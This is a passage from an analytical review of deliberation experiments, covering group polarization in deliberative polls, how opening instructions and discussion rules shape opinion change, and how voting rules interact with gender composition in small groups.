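Here $s_1$ and $\bar{A}_1$ are the standard deviation and average of the group's opinions before deliberation, and $s_2$ and $\bar{A}_2$ are the same measures afterward. $S$ is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below, so polarization is positive when the group moves toward the nearer end of the scale. $R$ is 1 if the group's socially advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below, so domination is positive when the group moves in their direction. Suppose a group's average support for more prison rises from 0.70 to 0.75, and the men in it started at 0.65. Its polarization is 0.05, and its domination by men is −0.05.

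| Measure | Share of cases above zero | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

The ranges for domination cover gender, education, income and all three combined. All the averages are small. A group of twenty would score about 0.015 on homogenization if one member near the bottom of the scale and one near the top each moved a tenth of the scale toward the middle. Groups became more moderate slightly more often than they polarized, the opposite of what Sunstein's law predicts.

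The groups' average net shift was 0.092 in one direction or the other, where the size of a group's net shift is the absolute value of its polarization score. The score itself averages out near zero because about as many groups moved inward as outward. This is strong evidence against a general outward drift in deliberative polls, but a group's members, its moderator or chance could still have affected which way it moved.

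The small numbers also warrant caution. Survey noise alone pushes the polarization score a little toward moderation, because a group whose first answers were too extreme by chance will tend to give more moderate ones the next time. The homogenization score does not correct for the narrowing that comes from repeating a survey.

The interpretation also depends on Luskin and colleagues' assumption that people who weigh the merits should polarize in about half of cases. They think selective media and segregated neighborhoods push people's everyday opinions away from the middle, while inattention and ignorance keep them near it, and they guess that these effects roughly balance. But on an obscure issue, where most people start in the middle because they have never thought about it, honest deliberation could move nearly every group away from the middle, and their measure would count that as polarization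 even though nothing had gone wrong.

As for whether better-off members dominated, they and the worse-off members moved toward each other, and the better-off moved slightly further. In keeping with this, *Discussion Group Composition and Deliberation Experience* (2017), which covers 27 deliberative polls from 2004, reports that women, young people, non-white participants and people without degrees generally rated the experience well. Neither result shows that everyone had an equal say, which researchers have studied separately by varying the number of women in a group.

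### A test at randomly assigned tables

The 339 tables at the budget meetings that Esterling and colleagues studied allow a more sensitive test. The standard calculation described earlier treats each survey answer separately, and single answers are noisy. Esterling and colleagues instead asked people about six ways to reduce the deficit, including taxing the rich, cutting defense and cutting entitlements such as Medicare. They divided each answer into three parts. Leaving out constants, person $i$'s answer about a policy at time $t$ is

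$$O^t_i = \theta^t_i + \zeta^t_i + \varepsilon^t_i$$

where $\theta$ is her general position from left to right, which affects her answers to several questions, $\zeta$ is her view of that particular policy beyond what her general position would predict, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Only changes in $\theta$ and $\zeta$ that come from the discussion count as persuasion. If someone turns against cuts to Medicare and also becomes keener on taxing the rich, much of that is a move in $\theta$. If she changes her mind about Medicare alone, it is mostly $\zeta$.

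They found that the more conservative a table was, the more its members moved in the conservative direction, and the effect on people's general positions was large. To test Sunstein's law, they looked at the shape of this relationship. If like-minded people drive each other to extremes, conservatives should move at an increasing rate as their tables become more conservative, so the graph should curve upward. Liberals should show the mirror image. The lines were roughly straight, and if anything they flattened out. Data from a 2007 event on health care in California showed the same pattern.

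The straight line suggests that a table of conservatives pulls its members about as much as one would expect from adding up each member's influence. This counts against the idea that the pull accelerates as a group becomes more like-minded, but it doesn't rule out everything Sunstein means by polarization. Conservatives at conservative tables still finished further right than they would have at liberal ones. Whether those tables also finished further right than they started depends on how far opinion everywhere was moving toward the center.

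People at the same table also tended to shift together on particular policies, in ways their general left-right positions did not explain. This tendency was about equally strong among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants who found the discussion informative tended to move toward policies their own side usually dislikes, liberals toward spending cuts and conservatives toward taxing the rich. Esterling and colleagues take this as a sign that people were responding to reasons. But it is only a correlation, and people who changed their minds have a motive to think they learned something. Each table also had its own moderator, which might partly explain the shared shifts.

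### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that the other members of a group influence a person's opinions. The second is that like-minded groups end up more extreme than they began. The budget meetings support the first claim but give little support to the second. Farrar and colleagues mostly found no evidence even for the first, possibly because they tested questions one at a time, while Esterling and colleagues gained precision by looking for a common shift underlying several answers.

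Random assignment also makes it hard to study very lopsided groups. If the public is evenly divided on a question, the chance that ten people drawn at random all start on the same side is 1 in 512. Among 330 such groups, researchers would have slightly less than an even chance of finding one. With three judges drawn from two equally large parties, the chance is 1 in 4, which helps explain why the courts provide so many like-minded panels. In a deliberative poll, nearly all the comparisons are between mixed groups that differ only slightly.

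These differences are small enough to hide a real effect. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and a person's final answer shifts by 0.2 points for each one-point difference in her companions' average opinion. The average for nine random companions has a standard deviation of only 1 (3 divided by the square root of 9), so random assignment typically changes her answer by about 0.2 points. Moving her from a group averaging 2 to one averaging 8 would change it by 1.2 points. A study using random groups might therefore find nothing while a study comparing those two groups finds a large effect, even if people are equally susceptible to influence in both.

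That explanation concerns composition and statistics, but the events also differed in procedure. The Colorado groups talked for fifteen minutes and tried to reach a verdict, while participants in the polls had a day and never had to agree on anything. Moderation is also part of procedure, and Esterling and colleagues think it helped to prevent polarization in the budget meetings, along with ground rules and balanced reading. Sunstein himself attributes the lack of polarization in Fishkin's polls to their setting, in which organizers present materials on each issue, whereas in the experiments behind his law the arguments came only from the participants. A briefing is information rather than procedure, though the people who design the procedure usually write or commission it.

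Luskin and colleagues credit both the composition of the groups, which were random, and the procedure, which involved no joint decisions or public announcements. Farrar and colleagues provide some evidence against the role of announcements, since they disclosed people's survey answers and found no effect.

There is some direct evidence that polarization depends on procedure. Sunstein describes an experiment in which some students worked at computers in separate rooms and others sat facing each other in one office. The experimenters told some students that they were taking part as members of a group, first-year psychology students, and others that they were taking part as individuals. Everyone heard that people like them tended to favor a particular side. Among students in separate rooms, stressing the group produced the most polarization in the experiment and stressing the individual produced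 the least. Among those who sat together, the instructions made no significant difference. When members could not see each other, changing the instructions was enough to increase polarization, even though the members were no more alike.

We cannot tell from the larger studies how much of the gap between Colorado and the deliberative polls comes from rules like these. J-PAL notes that the design of the three polls could not isolate which structural features produced their results, and Esterling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the setting. The Colorado groups were like-minded, talked briefly and were asked for a verdict, while the polls used mixed groups with moderators, briefings and private answers. To separate the effect of the rules from the effect of who is in the group, researchers have to test like-minded groups under both kinds of rules, as some have since done.

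## Changing the rules of discussion

In March 2012 the assembly revising the constitution of the Swiss canton of Geneva was debating whether foreigners should have the vote. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) put the same question to groups of students and varied what the moderator asked of them at the start. They assigned students to these openings at random and gave them no briefing.

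### Three openings in Geneva

The 122 students met on two evenings. Foreign citizens made up 44 percent of them, a little more than their share of the canton's adult legal residents. The students discussed whether foreigners who had lived there legally for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. At the time, foreigners had to live in Switzerland for twelve years before they could apply for ordinary naturalization, and the process took about another four years.

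Everyone heard the same welcome address, which asked them to argue from principles and the general interest, give reasons, and listen with respect. They then split into twelve groups of nine to eleven. The moderators, all young men whom the researchers had trained, only managed requests to speak.

In four groups, the moderator asked each student to begin by taking a position and justifying it. In another four, he asked students only to introduce themselves at first, without taking a stance. In the last four, he asked them to start with the values, principles and facts that might bear on the question, and told them he would ask everyone to take a stance and justify it after about 40 minutes. The researchers expected this "reflection first" version to combine good arguments with open minds.

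The groups talked for about 75 minutes. The students then had 15 minutes to fill in and sign recommendation forms, as a group or separately, before answering a second questionnaire. Baccaro and colleagues measured support for foreigners' political rights by averaging six answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The average before discussion was 6.3.

| Opening instruction | Directional change | Absolute change | Change in factual knowledge |
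|---|---|---|---|
| Take no position | −1.37 (0.52) | 1.83 (0.30) | 0.02 (0.04) |
| Take a position | +0.02 (0.31) | 1.03 (0.17) | 0.07 (0.03) |
| Reflect first | +0.07 (0.32) | 1.20 (0.25) | 0.08 (0.03) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors, which indicate how much each estimate could vary by chance. Directional change is the average movement toward one side, and absolute change is the average distance people moved either way. If one student moves up a point and another moves down a point, the directional change is 0 and the absolute change is 1. Students who began by taking a position changed their answers by about a point on average, but their movements canceled out. Some of that change is probably noise from answering a survey twice.

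When students took no position at the outset, support fell by more than a fifth of its starting level. Checking whether this fall differs from the changes in the other conditions by more than chance requires a direct comparison, because one change can be clearly different from zero and another not, without the two being clearly different from each other. The standard error of the gap between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. By this calculation, the change in the no-position groups differs from the change in the position groups by 2.3 standard errors and from the change in the reflection groups by 2.4. Researchers usually take a gap of more than about 2 standard errors as a sign that chance is not the whole explanation.

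The results on learning fail the same test. Baccaro and colleagues report significant learning in two conditions and none in the third, but the conditions differ by only about one standard error. The gains are also small. The knowledge measure combines answers to eleven factual questions, and if it runs from 0 to 1, as seems likely from its values, a gain of 0.08 is less than one extra correct answer. The students had no booklet and no experts, so they could learn facts only from one another.

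### What the students said

Baccaro and colleagues also coded all 1,361 contributions to the discussions.

| Share of contributions that | Take no position | Take a position | Reflect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a position | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Offered a relevant consideration | 81% | 91% | 81% |
| Had no real content | 16% | 7% | 15% |
| Told a story | 8% | 12% | 11% |
| Argued explicitly for extending rights | 2% | 13% | 8% |
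| Argued explicitly against | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The instruction to withhold positions applied only to the opening remarks, but the no-position groups never caught up in stating them. Speaking time was more equal in these groups than in the position groups, but only by a second or two. When students took a stance, they gave a reason for it 76 percent of the time in the no-position groups, 85 percent in the position groups and 92 percent in the reflection groups, but these differences could be due to chance.

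From these figures, Baccaro and colleagues conclude that there may be a trade-off, in which rules that make people's opinions easier to change also make the discussion worse. The reflection groups don't fit this well. They offered relevant considerations no more often than the no-position groups and made almost as many empty remarks, yet their average opinion did not fall. Poor discussion therefore can't fully explain why opinion fell in the no-position groups. The comparisons also appear to treat each contribution as an independent observation, although remarks in the same conversation influence one another, so the differences are less certain than they look.

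It is hard to see from the transcripts what turned the students against extending the vote. Groups averaged 113 contributions, so 1 percent is about one explicit argument against in a whole evening's discussion. The clearest difference is in the number of arguments for extending it, about two in a typical no-position group and fifteen in a typical position group. Perhaps students who had held that view mainly because it seemed to be the accepted one came to doubt it when they heard few people defend foreigners' rights.

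The researchers find the fall troubling, partly because most political theorists think long-term residents should not remain without a vote. If the theorists are right, that is a reason to dislike the result. But it isn't independent evidence that the procedure was bad, because judging a procedure by whether it leads to the right answer requires already knowing the answer.

### How the opening changed the influence of the group

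Some groups happened to be more favorable than others before they began. Baccaro and colleagues used these chance differences to measure how much the other members mattered under each opening. They fitted the following equation separately for each condition:

$$O^1_i - O^0_i = a + b\,M_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the change in student $i$'s opinion, and $M_i$ is the median opinion that the other members of her group held beforehand. As in the calculation for random seating, $b$ measures the other members' influence. The last two columns below show the changes that the fitted equations predict when $M_i$ is 6 and when it is 8.

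| Opening instruction | $b$ | Companions at 6 | Companions at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take no position | 1.14 (0.24) | −1.98 | +0.30 |
| Take a position | 0.17 (0.38) | −0.29 | +0.05 |
| Reflect first | 0.49 (0.35) | −0.14 | +0.84 |

Placing a student with strongly favorable companions instead of mildly favorable ones changes her predicted shift by 2.3 points under the no-position rule, but by only 0.3 points when everyone states a position first. If these estimates are right, the opening instruction strongly affected how much group composition mattered.

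The comparison between the first two openings gives

$$\frac{1.141 - 0.171}{\sqrt{0.236^2 + 0.380^2}} \approx 2.2$$

so the coefficients differ by about 2.2 standard errors. The no-position and reflection groups differ by only about 1.5, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that stating positions first reduced the group's influence, and weak evidence that reflecting first did.

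Even "moderate" may overstate the evidence, because each condition had only four groups. A stricter test would treat the eight groups in each comparison as independent observations and require a gap of about 2.45 standard errors. Neither the coefficients nor the falls in average opinion quite reach that. Combining the position and reflection groups, which had similar results, would give a gap in average opinion of about 2.5 standard errors, above the threshold of about 2.2 for that comparison. But the researchers had expected the reflection groups to change their minds more than the position groups, so one would choose to combine them only after seeing the results.

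The coefficient of 1.14 is probably also too high because its calculation, unlike the one for random seating, doesn't adjust for each person's own starting opinion. A student isn't counted among her own companions, so their median is slightly lower if she is near the top of her group than if she is near the bottom. People who give an unusually high answer the first time also tend to give a lower one the second time. Together, these effects create a positive coefficient even if nobody influences anybody. They should occur under all three openings, so they don't obviously explain the gap between the openings, but they make the size of the coefficient hard to trust.

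The direction of the changes is also odd. In the no-position groups, the fitted equation predicts that students became less favorable to foreigners' rights unless their companions' median was above 7.7. A group with a median of 6 mildly favors those rights, so the law of group polarization predicts that it will become more favorable, but it became less so. Simple conformity would not have lowered the average either.

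It is also unclear how far the results extend. The participants were students, who are practiced at producing arguments, and they discussed a single issue on which their peers probably expected a foreigner-friendly answer. Asking for positions at the start might work differently on an issue without such an expectation, or with the opposite one. A balanced briefing might have supplied the arguments that the no-position groups rarely made, and so reduced the difference. The students were not surveyed again later, so it is not known whether their new opinions lasted. One of the journal's reviewers suggested that the no-position students had become more open-minded and might reach better-considered views after further discussion. Baccaro and colleagues looked for signs of this in the recommendation forms, where reflective students might have added more comments. They counted 10 written remarks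 from the no-position groups, 7 from the position groups and 17 from the reflection groups, which is weak evidence either way.

### Like-minded groups with and without rules

In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) varied the rules of discussion in groups of like-minded people to learn how far rules could explain the contrast between Colorado and the deliberative polls. The groups that talked freely polarized, but those that followed deliberative norms did not.

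The experiment took place in Finland in November 2014 and concerned the status of Swedish, the country's second national language. Finnish-speaking pupils have to study Swedish at school, and a citizens' initiative to end the requirement was in the news. A companion article in Swedish, *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018), gives the details. The researchers sent a survey to 35,000 Finnish speakers and received about 7,300 replies. They added up each person's answers to fourteen statements to get a score from 0 (most negative about Swedish) to 14 (most positive). People who scored 6 or below formed one camp and people who scored above 8 formed the other. The researchers did not invite those in between.

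The companion article analyzes 187 participants, some of whom met face to face over a weekend and some online by webcam. Within each camp, the researchers assigned people at random to groups with or without rules. All of them read the same neutral fact sheet and talked for two hours. In the groups with rules, a moderator enforced five:

- Everyone should be able to take part equally.
- There are no right or wrong opinions, and nobody has the final truth.
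- People should always try to give reasons for their opinions.
- They should treat each other with respect, and be open to other views and to the fact that people in society disagree.
- They should try to put themselves in other people's position and look at things from different angles.

In the other groups, a moderator was present but did not intervene. Nobody knew beforehand that the experiment was about like-minded groups.

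| Camp | Procedure | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Swedish | No rules | 4.15 | −0.25 |
| Negative about Swedish | Rules and moderator | 4.15 | +0.32 |
| Positive about Swedish | No rules | 10.18 | +0.37 |
| Positive about Swedish | Rules and moderator | 10.24 | −0.03 |

Without rules, both camps became more extreme, but with rules the negative camp became more moderate and the positive camp did not shift. Lindell and colleagues combine these shifts into one polarization score, which is positive when people move further toward their own side. The score was +0.31 without rules and −0.16 with them.

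The made-up example of harsh and lenient groups follows this pattern. The final opinion, averaged over the two camps, was about 7.2 without rules and 7.3 with them, but the final gap between the camps was 6.65 points without rules and 5.74 with them.

The two polarization scores differ by 0.47 points on a 14-point scale, or about 3 percent of the scale. This effect is small compared with the initial disagreement, since the camps started about 6 points apart. In Geneva, the gap between the no-position and position groups was about 14 percent of the scale, though that result came from far fewer groups. A two-hour discussion may not show what the same rules would do over years.

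Opinions sometimes moved more on particular statements. Among people who were negative about Swedish, agreement that bilingualism benefits the Finnish economy fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 without rules and rose by 0.05 with them. In the positive camp, support for making school Swedish voluntary rose by 0.09 among people who had discussed under the rules and fell slightly among those who had discussed without them. The differences were most consistent on statements about school Swedish. The researchers find this notable because the school requirement was the part of the issue people were arguing about at the time, and some scholars doubt that deliberation can change opinions on live controversies.

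The statistical evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming. Lindell and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference in polarization. They used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction, and a significance threshold of 10 percent instead of the usual 5. Taken alone, the outward movement in the negative camp could easily be due to chance. The tests also don't account for the similarity of people who took part in the same discussion, and doing so would make the results less certain.

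### What an earlier experiment in Turku adds

Some of the same researchers had run an experiment on immigration in Turku, in southwestern Finland, in 2012. They assigned 207 people to like-minded or mixed groups and gave every group the same kind of briefing, written rules and trained moderator. Anti-immigration participants in mixed groups became 1.8 points more tolerant on a similar 14-point scale. Those in like-minded groups also became more tolerant, by 0.67 points, even though they had no opponents to persuade them. The law of group polarization predicts that they would become less tolerant.

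The experiment varied who sat together but not how they talked. It included no like-minded groups without rules, so it did not test whether the rules prevented polarization. Such groups might not have polarized either. The briefing might have prevented it, or people who had only just met might not have formed the kind of group identity that encourages it. Participants were also never told what their groups had in common, so they may have argued as though an opponent were present. The experiment on Swedish, two years later, removed the rules at random, so these alternatives cannot explain the difference between procedures.

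Unlike the comparison on Swedish, the Turku study had a control group of 369 people who only answered surveys. Opponents of immigration in that group became more tolerant by 0.49 points, and supporters became less tolerant by 0.51. Some drift of this kind was to be expected, because the researchers had selected people with clear views for or against immigration. Subtracting this drift leaves a change of only 0.18 for the opponents in like-minded groups, compared with 1.3 for those in mixed groups. The opponents in like-minded groups became still more tolerant over the next three weeks, reaching 1.1 points above their starting level, but there was no control measurement for that period.

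In Turku, then, composition mattered a good deal even with rules and a moderator. The drift also affects the interpretation of the experiment on Swedish. If answering twice would by itself have moved people there inward by half a point, the groups with rules, which moved inward by 0.16, ended up more extreme than they would have without any discussion. The groups without rules would have polarized more than their score suggests. The difference between the two procedures would remain, since both used the same surveys, but the rules would have reduced polarization rather than prevented it.

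### Why the rules might have mattered

Public commitment is one possible mechanism. A student who has told nine others that foreigners should vote, and why, may be reluctant to take it back an hour later. Baccaro and colleagues cite older psychological research in which public commitment made people's opinions harder to change, and negotiators' advice to delay stating positions for the same reason. This explanation fits the finding that students in the position groups changed their views little in absolute terms and were only weakly influenced by other members. But if commitment is the reason, their stable views don't show that they had thought harder, and they may have stayed independent of the group partly because they didn't listen.

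The reflection groups complicate this explanation. For the first 40 minutes their members had no public position to protect, yet on average they ended up where the committed students did. Perhaps a commitment late in the discussion is enough, since it still came before the final questionnaire. Even so, commitment explains only why opinions didn't change in some groups, not why they fell in the others.

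Baccaro and colleagues suspect conformity in the no-position groups, because students moved in opposite directions depending on who was with them. But people in these groups rarely said where they stood, so anyone conforming would have had to guess the others' views from their stories, questions and tone. If students underestimated the others' support for foreigners' rights, conformity could have lowered the average, which it would not do if everyone knew everyone's opinion. This would explain how companions could have a strong influence while support generally fell. Researchers could test it by asking students at the end what they thought the others believed.

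Exposure to counterarguments is a more natural explanation of the Finnish results. Members of a like-minded group have no opponents to argue the other side, so they have to do so themselves, and the rules about giving reasons and taking other perspectives encourage this. Some of the shifts in opinion fit this explanation, such as the positive camp's greater sympathy for voluntary Swedish. But Lindell and colleagues tested the rules and the moderator together and did not measure whether more counterarguments came up. Another possibility is that participants took the rule that no opinion is right or wrong as a hint that the organizers would like a moderate answer. That rule also comes close to being a reason for moderation, unlike speaking order, so it is not obviously an arbitrary feature of the procedure.

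Goyal and colleagues provide some evidence on which arguments influence groups. In a third event, with 617 participants in 116 groups, they used language models to help code 6,232 discussion statements and compared them with the survey answers. The more support people voiced for a proposal, the more their group tended to shift toward it. The link was stronger when the statements were well justified, but not when they contained new arguments. This counts against the idea that people were only following the mood of the group, since the quality of the justifications should not then have mattered much, or only picking up new arguments, since novelty should then have mattered. These are correlations, though, and a group that is already warming to a proposal may also produce better arguments for it.

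### Separating information, reflection and discussion

In *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, Maier and Bächtiger (2024) ruled out pressure from companions by having people consider the question from Geneva alone. In the fall of 2020 they randomly assigned 286 German citizens to three conditions. One group read three arguments for letting foreigners vote and three against. Another read the same arguments and then wrote replies to two comments, one on each side, which the researchers had written but made to look like they came from other participants. A control group read a general text about voting rights.

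Average support started at 41 on a scale from 0 to 100, so these participants were more skeptical than the Geneva students. Without statistical adjustments, opinion change did not clearly differ among the three conditions. After adjusting for background characteristics and related attitudes, those who wrote replies ended about 5 points less favorable than the control group. Among people who began with negative views, 37 percent of those who wrote replies became more negative, compared with 24 percent of the controls. Maier and Bächtiger call this a clarification effect, meaning that people worked out where they stood and became firmer about it. Those who wrote replies could also list, on average, about half an argument more than the others, counting arguments both for and against.

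This effect is fragile because it appears only after adjustment. If it is real, it shows that people can become less supportive of letting foreigners vote even when they have no group to conform to and haven't forgotten the arguments on the other side. Many participants wrote that foreigners who want to vote should become citizens, or that the right to vote should come with a citizen's obligations. Some of the Geneva students may have found similar reasons convincing. But those reasons can't explain the difference between the Geneva conditions, because the students who took positions or reflected first had the same chance to think of them.

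*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) compared discussion with solitary reflection among 402 constituents of two US senators. One group discussed immigration reform in moderated text chats. Another worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire that made it hard to rush. A third had access to the same material but could skip it. Compared with the third group, the discussion group scored 9 percentage points higher on questions about whether they had learned something or changed their minds, and the reflection group scored 5 points higher. On factual questions, the discussion group scored 4 points higher than the third group and the reflection group 7 points higher, though the difference between discussion and reflection could be due to chance.

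The experiment did not measure which way opinions moved, so it can't show whether the two procedures lead to different conclusions. People who had to attend a scheduled chat may also have differed from people who could answer a survey at any time, and Minozzi and colleagues used statistical weights to correct for this. Still, feeling that one has changed one's mind seems only loosely related to knowing more about the issue. In Turku, too, people who learned more about immigration did not change their opinions more than people who learned little.

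*Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change* (Tabero, Maier and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller design for a British replication of the German experiment. The design adds live text discussion between participants and includes groups that reflect or discuss without first receiving information. The DFG, Germany's main research funding body, lists a related project comparing Germany, France and Spain. If live discussion moves British participants in a direction that reading and solitary reflection do not, the other participants are probably the reason. To learn whether how a discussion opens matters as much as it seemed to in Geneva, researchers would also have to vary the opening instruction and run many more than four groups with each version.

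## Voting rules and moderators

How a society should divide its income is closer to a pure choice of values than whether foreigners should vote or Finnish pupils should have to learn Swedish, though all three questions depend partly on what people think the consequences would be. It is closer still when the people choosing don't know whether they will end up rich or poor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, put the income question to groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland. Most groups settled on the same kind of principle, which is probably the best experimental evidence that deliberating groups converge on values.

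### Choosing how to share income

The experiments imitate Rawls's original position. Rawls argued that people there would make the worst-off members of society as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would maximize average utility, which is roughly how well off people are on average. Frohlich and Oppenheimer doubted that any philosopher could work out alone what a varied group would agree on, so they asked real groups.

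The students read about four principles:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible (Rawls's answer).
- Make the average income as high as possible (close to Harsanyi's).
- Make the average as high as possible, provided nobody falls below a guaranteed minimum, or "floor", that the group sets.
- Make the average as high as possible, provided the gap between the highest and lowest incomes stays within a limit that the group sets.

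Discussion lasted about 25 minutes on average, and nearly all the groups had to choose a principle unanimously. In most of the experiments, the researchers then picked an income distribution that fitted the group's principle, gave each member a random place in it and paid them accordingly. In the others, members earned money by correcting spelling mistakes, but they had to choose a principle before they knew the task.

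Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 chose the average with a floor, 10 the average alone, 7 the average with a limited gap, and 1 Rawls's principle. The choice was similar across countries. Under the basic design, all 14 North American groups and 9 of 12 Polish ones chose a floor, although Poland was under communist rule at the time. Seven other groups, all in Poland, never agreed on a principle. The experimenters there had mistakenly asked for a vote after five minutes, while North American groups could talk for as long as any member wanted.

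This much agreement is less surprising given that 57 percent of the students ranked the average with a floor first before any discussion. If the students had been randomly assigned to groups, and each group had adopted the principle with the most first-place rankings among its members at that point, breaking ties by lot, about 77 percent of groups would have chosen a floor. The actual figure was 78 percent, so the groups may have agreed with each other mainly because most students already favored the same principle.

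Frohlich and Oppenheimer saw this danger, and granted that recording existing attitudes would reveal little about justice. They replied that the discussion changed people's minds. The share who privately ranked the average with a floor first rose from 58 percent just before the discussion to 70 percent just after the decision. In ten other groups, the researchers imposed that principle without discussion, and the number who ranked it first stayed at 25 out of 50. This is decent evidence that discussing and deciding added support, though some students may just have been sticking to what they had agreed to minutes earlier. In about three-quarters of the unanimous groups, at least one member privately preferred a different principle from the one the group chose.

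A few groups may have chosen something other than a floor because of how the conversation happened to go. In one, a student announced that he was judging as "some kind of god" looking down on society, rather than as someone who might land anywhere in it. His view prevailed, and the group chose to maximize the average without a floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat such cases as occasional noise, and since 63 of the 81 groups chose a floor, they can't have been very common.

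### The same principle with different floors

A group that chooses a floor also has to say how high it should be. If $\bar{x}$ is the average income, $x_{\min}$ the lowest income and $f$ the floor, the popular principle is

$$\text{maximize } \bar{x} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{\min} \ge f$$

What this recommends depends heavily on $f$. Suppose a society can choose among three made-up distributions:

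| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| B | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| C | $15,000 | $22,000 |

A group that sets the floor at $2,000 gets A, the same society it would get by maximizing the average. With a floor of $10,000 it gets B, and with a floor of $14,000 it gets C, Rawls's choice. Three groups could therefore agree on the principle and still pick three different societies. One student noticed this, remarking that too high a floor was "kind of like maximizing the floor".

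The actual floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, with more than half between $10,000 and $14,000. The average was between $10,000 and $11,300 at each of the three North American universities and $19,700 in Warsaw. Because of the five-minute vote, the Polish groups differed from the others in procedure as well as composition, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to nationality.

Groups whose members were keener on redistribution set higher floors, and this accounted for 44 percent of the variation between groups. But the students answered the questions about redistribution after the experiment, so agreeing on a generous floor may have made some of them keener. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also varied the procedure, for example by removing every mention of justice from the instructions, or by giving students $40 in advance and letting them lose some of it. None of these changes made a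 significant difference to the floor. But with only three to seven groups on each side of a comparison, they could have detected only a very large effect.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer interpret the principle as the product of impartial reasoning and the level of the floor as the product of bargaining between people who weigh need, desert and incentives differently. They think disagreement about the floor does not undermine agreement on the principle. That seems right, since almost everyone rejected letting the poor fall without limit. But the principle leaves open how much the rest of society should give up for the worst off, which is most of what Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about.

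### The voting rule and the number of women

Nearly all of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups decided unanimously, so their results are little evidence about other voting rules. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) adapted the task to test them. They ran 94 groups of five people at two American sites. They randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. The groups had no moderator. Members talked, voted by secret ballot and then corrected spelling mistakes for money, as in the original.

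The table shows the average share of the conversation that each man and each woman took. An equal share would be 20 percent.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: men | Majority rule: women | Unanimity: men | Unanimity: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

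Under majority rule, a woman among four men spoke for 13 percent of the time, and women in groups with only one man spoke for about 20 percent each. Under unanimity, the number of women made no difference to how much each of them spoke. The effect of gender composition on women's participation therefore depended on the voting rule, and someone who studied groups under only one rule would miss this.

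Karpowitz and colleagues explain this by how each rule affects people who are outnumbered. Under majority rule, three members can decide without the other two, so a lone woman has little reason to think her view will count, and the others have little reason to draw it out. Adding women gives them more voting power. Under unanimity, the group needs everyone's consent, so it has to hear the lone woman out. The same is true for a lone man, whose share of the conversation rises from 18 percent under majority rule to 29 percent. Unanimity helps whoever is outnumbered, but men tend to speak more to begin with, so a lone woman ends up close to an equal share of the conversation, while a lone man ends up with well over an equal share.

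The groups with three women don't fit the pattern well, since the men in them still talked far more than the women under majority rule. Perhaps women need a large majority before their numbers help, or perhaps this result is due to chance, as each combination had only six to ten groups. The overall interaction is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is fairly good evidence. All the participants were white and non-Hispanic because the researchers did not have enough groups to study race as well.

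Influence followed a similar pattern. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were outnumbered, a woman ranked first or tied for first in 13 percent of majority-rule groups and 25 percent of unanimity-rule groups. Where women outnumbered men, the figures were 73 and 53 percent. Part of the reason may be how members treated each other. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant report that when women were few and groups decided by majority rule, the interruptions women received were negative on balance, and that these women then lost influence, both in their own view and in the view of others.

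The groups differed in their conclusions as well as in speaking time and influence. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert, in *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women’s Distinctive Voice?*, studied what members talked about and what minimum income they set. Under majority rule, women in groups with many women were more likely to bring up children, families and the poor, and less likely to bring up topics that men tend to raise, such as taxes. These shifts accompanied decisions that were more generous to the poor. Under unanimity, the number of women mattered much less. The voting rule therefore seems to affect how strongly a group's composition is reflected in the level of its minimum income, which also varied among Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups.

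It is less clear that the talk caused the generosity. The researchers assigned the rule and the number of women at random, but not what people said. In American surveys, women care more than men about poverty on average, so a group with more women may set a higher minimum because more of its members want one. The rule could also change the minimum through votes alone, without changing anyone's values. Three women who want a high minimum can outvote two men under majority rule, but under unanimity, one man can hold out.

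### Voting rules that made little difference

Other experiments have found less of an effect from the decision rule. Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010) had Finnish citizens deliberate about nuclear power, with some groups ending in a secret ballot and others writing a common statement. Opinion changes did not differ systematically between the two kinds of group, even though writing a statement together might be expected to push people toward agreement.

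In *Essays on Deliberation and Voting in Small-Groups*, Jachimowicz (2025) gave each of 216 people ten points, worth €5, and asked how many to keep and how many to give to a local organization that helps refugees. They decided first alone, then in groups of three after an online chat, and then alone again. About half the groups had to decide unanimously. The others used the median rule, under which the middle of the three votes becomes the group's decision, so members don't have to persuade each other.

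| Points kept | Alone, before | In the group | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of selfish people | 9.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Groups of generous people | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Mixed groups | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

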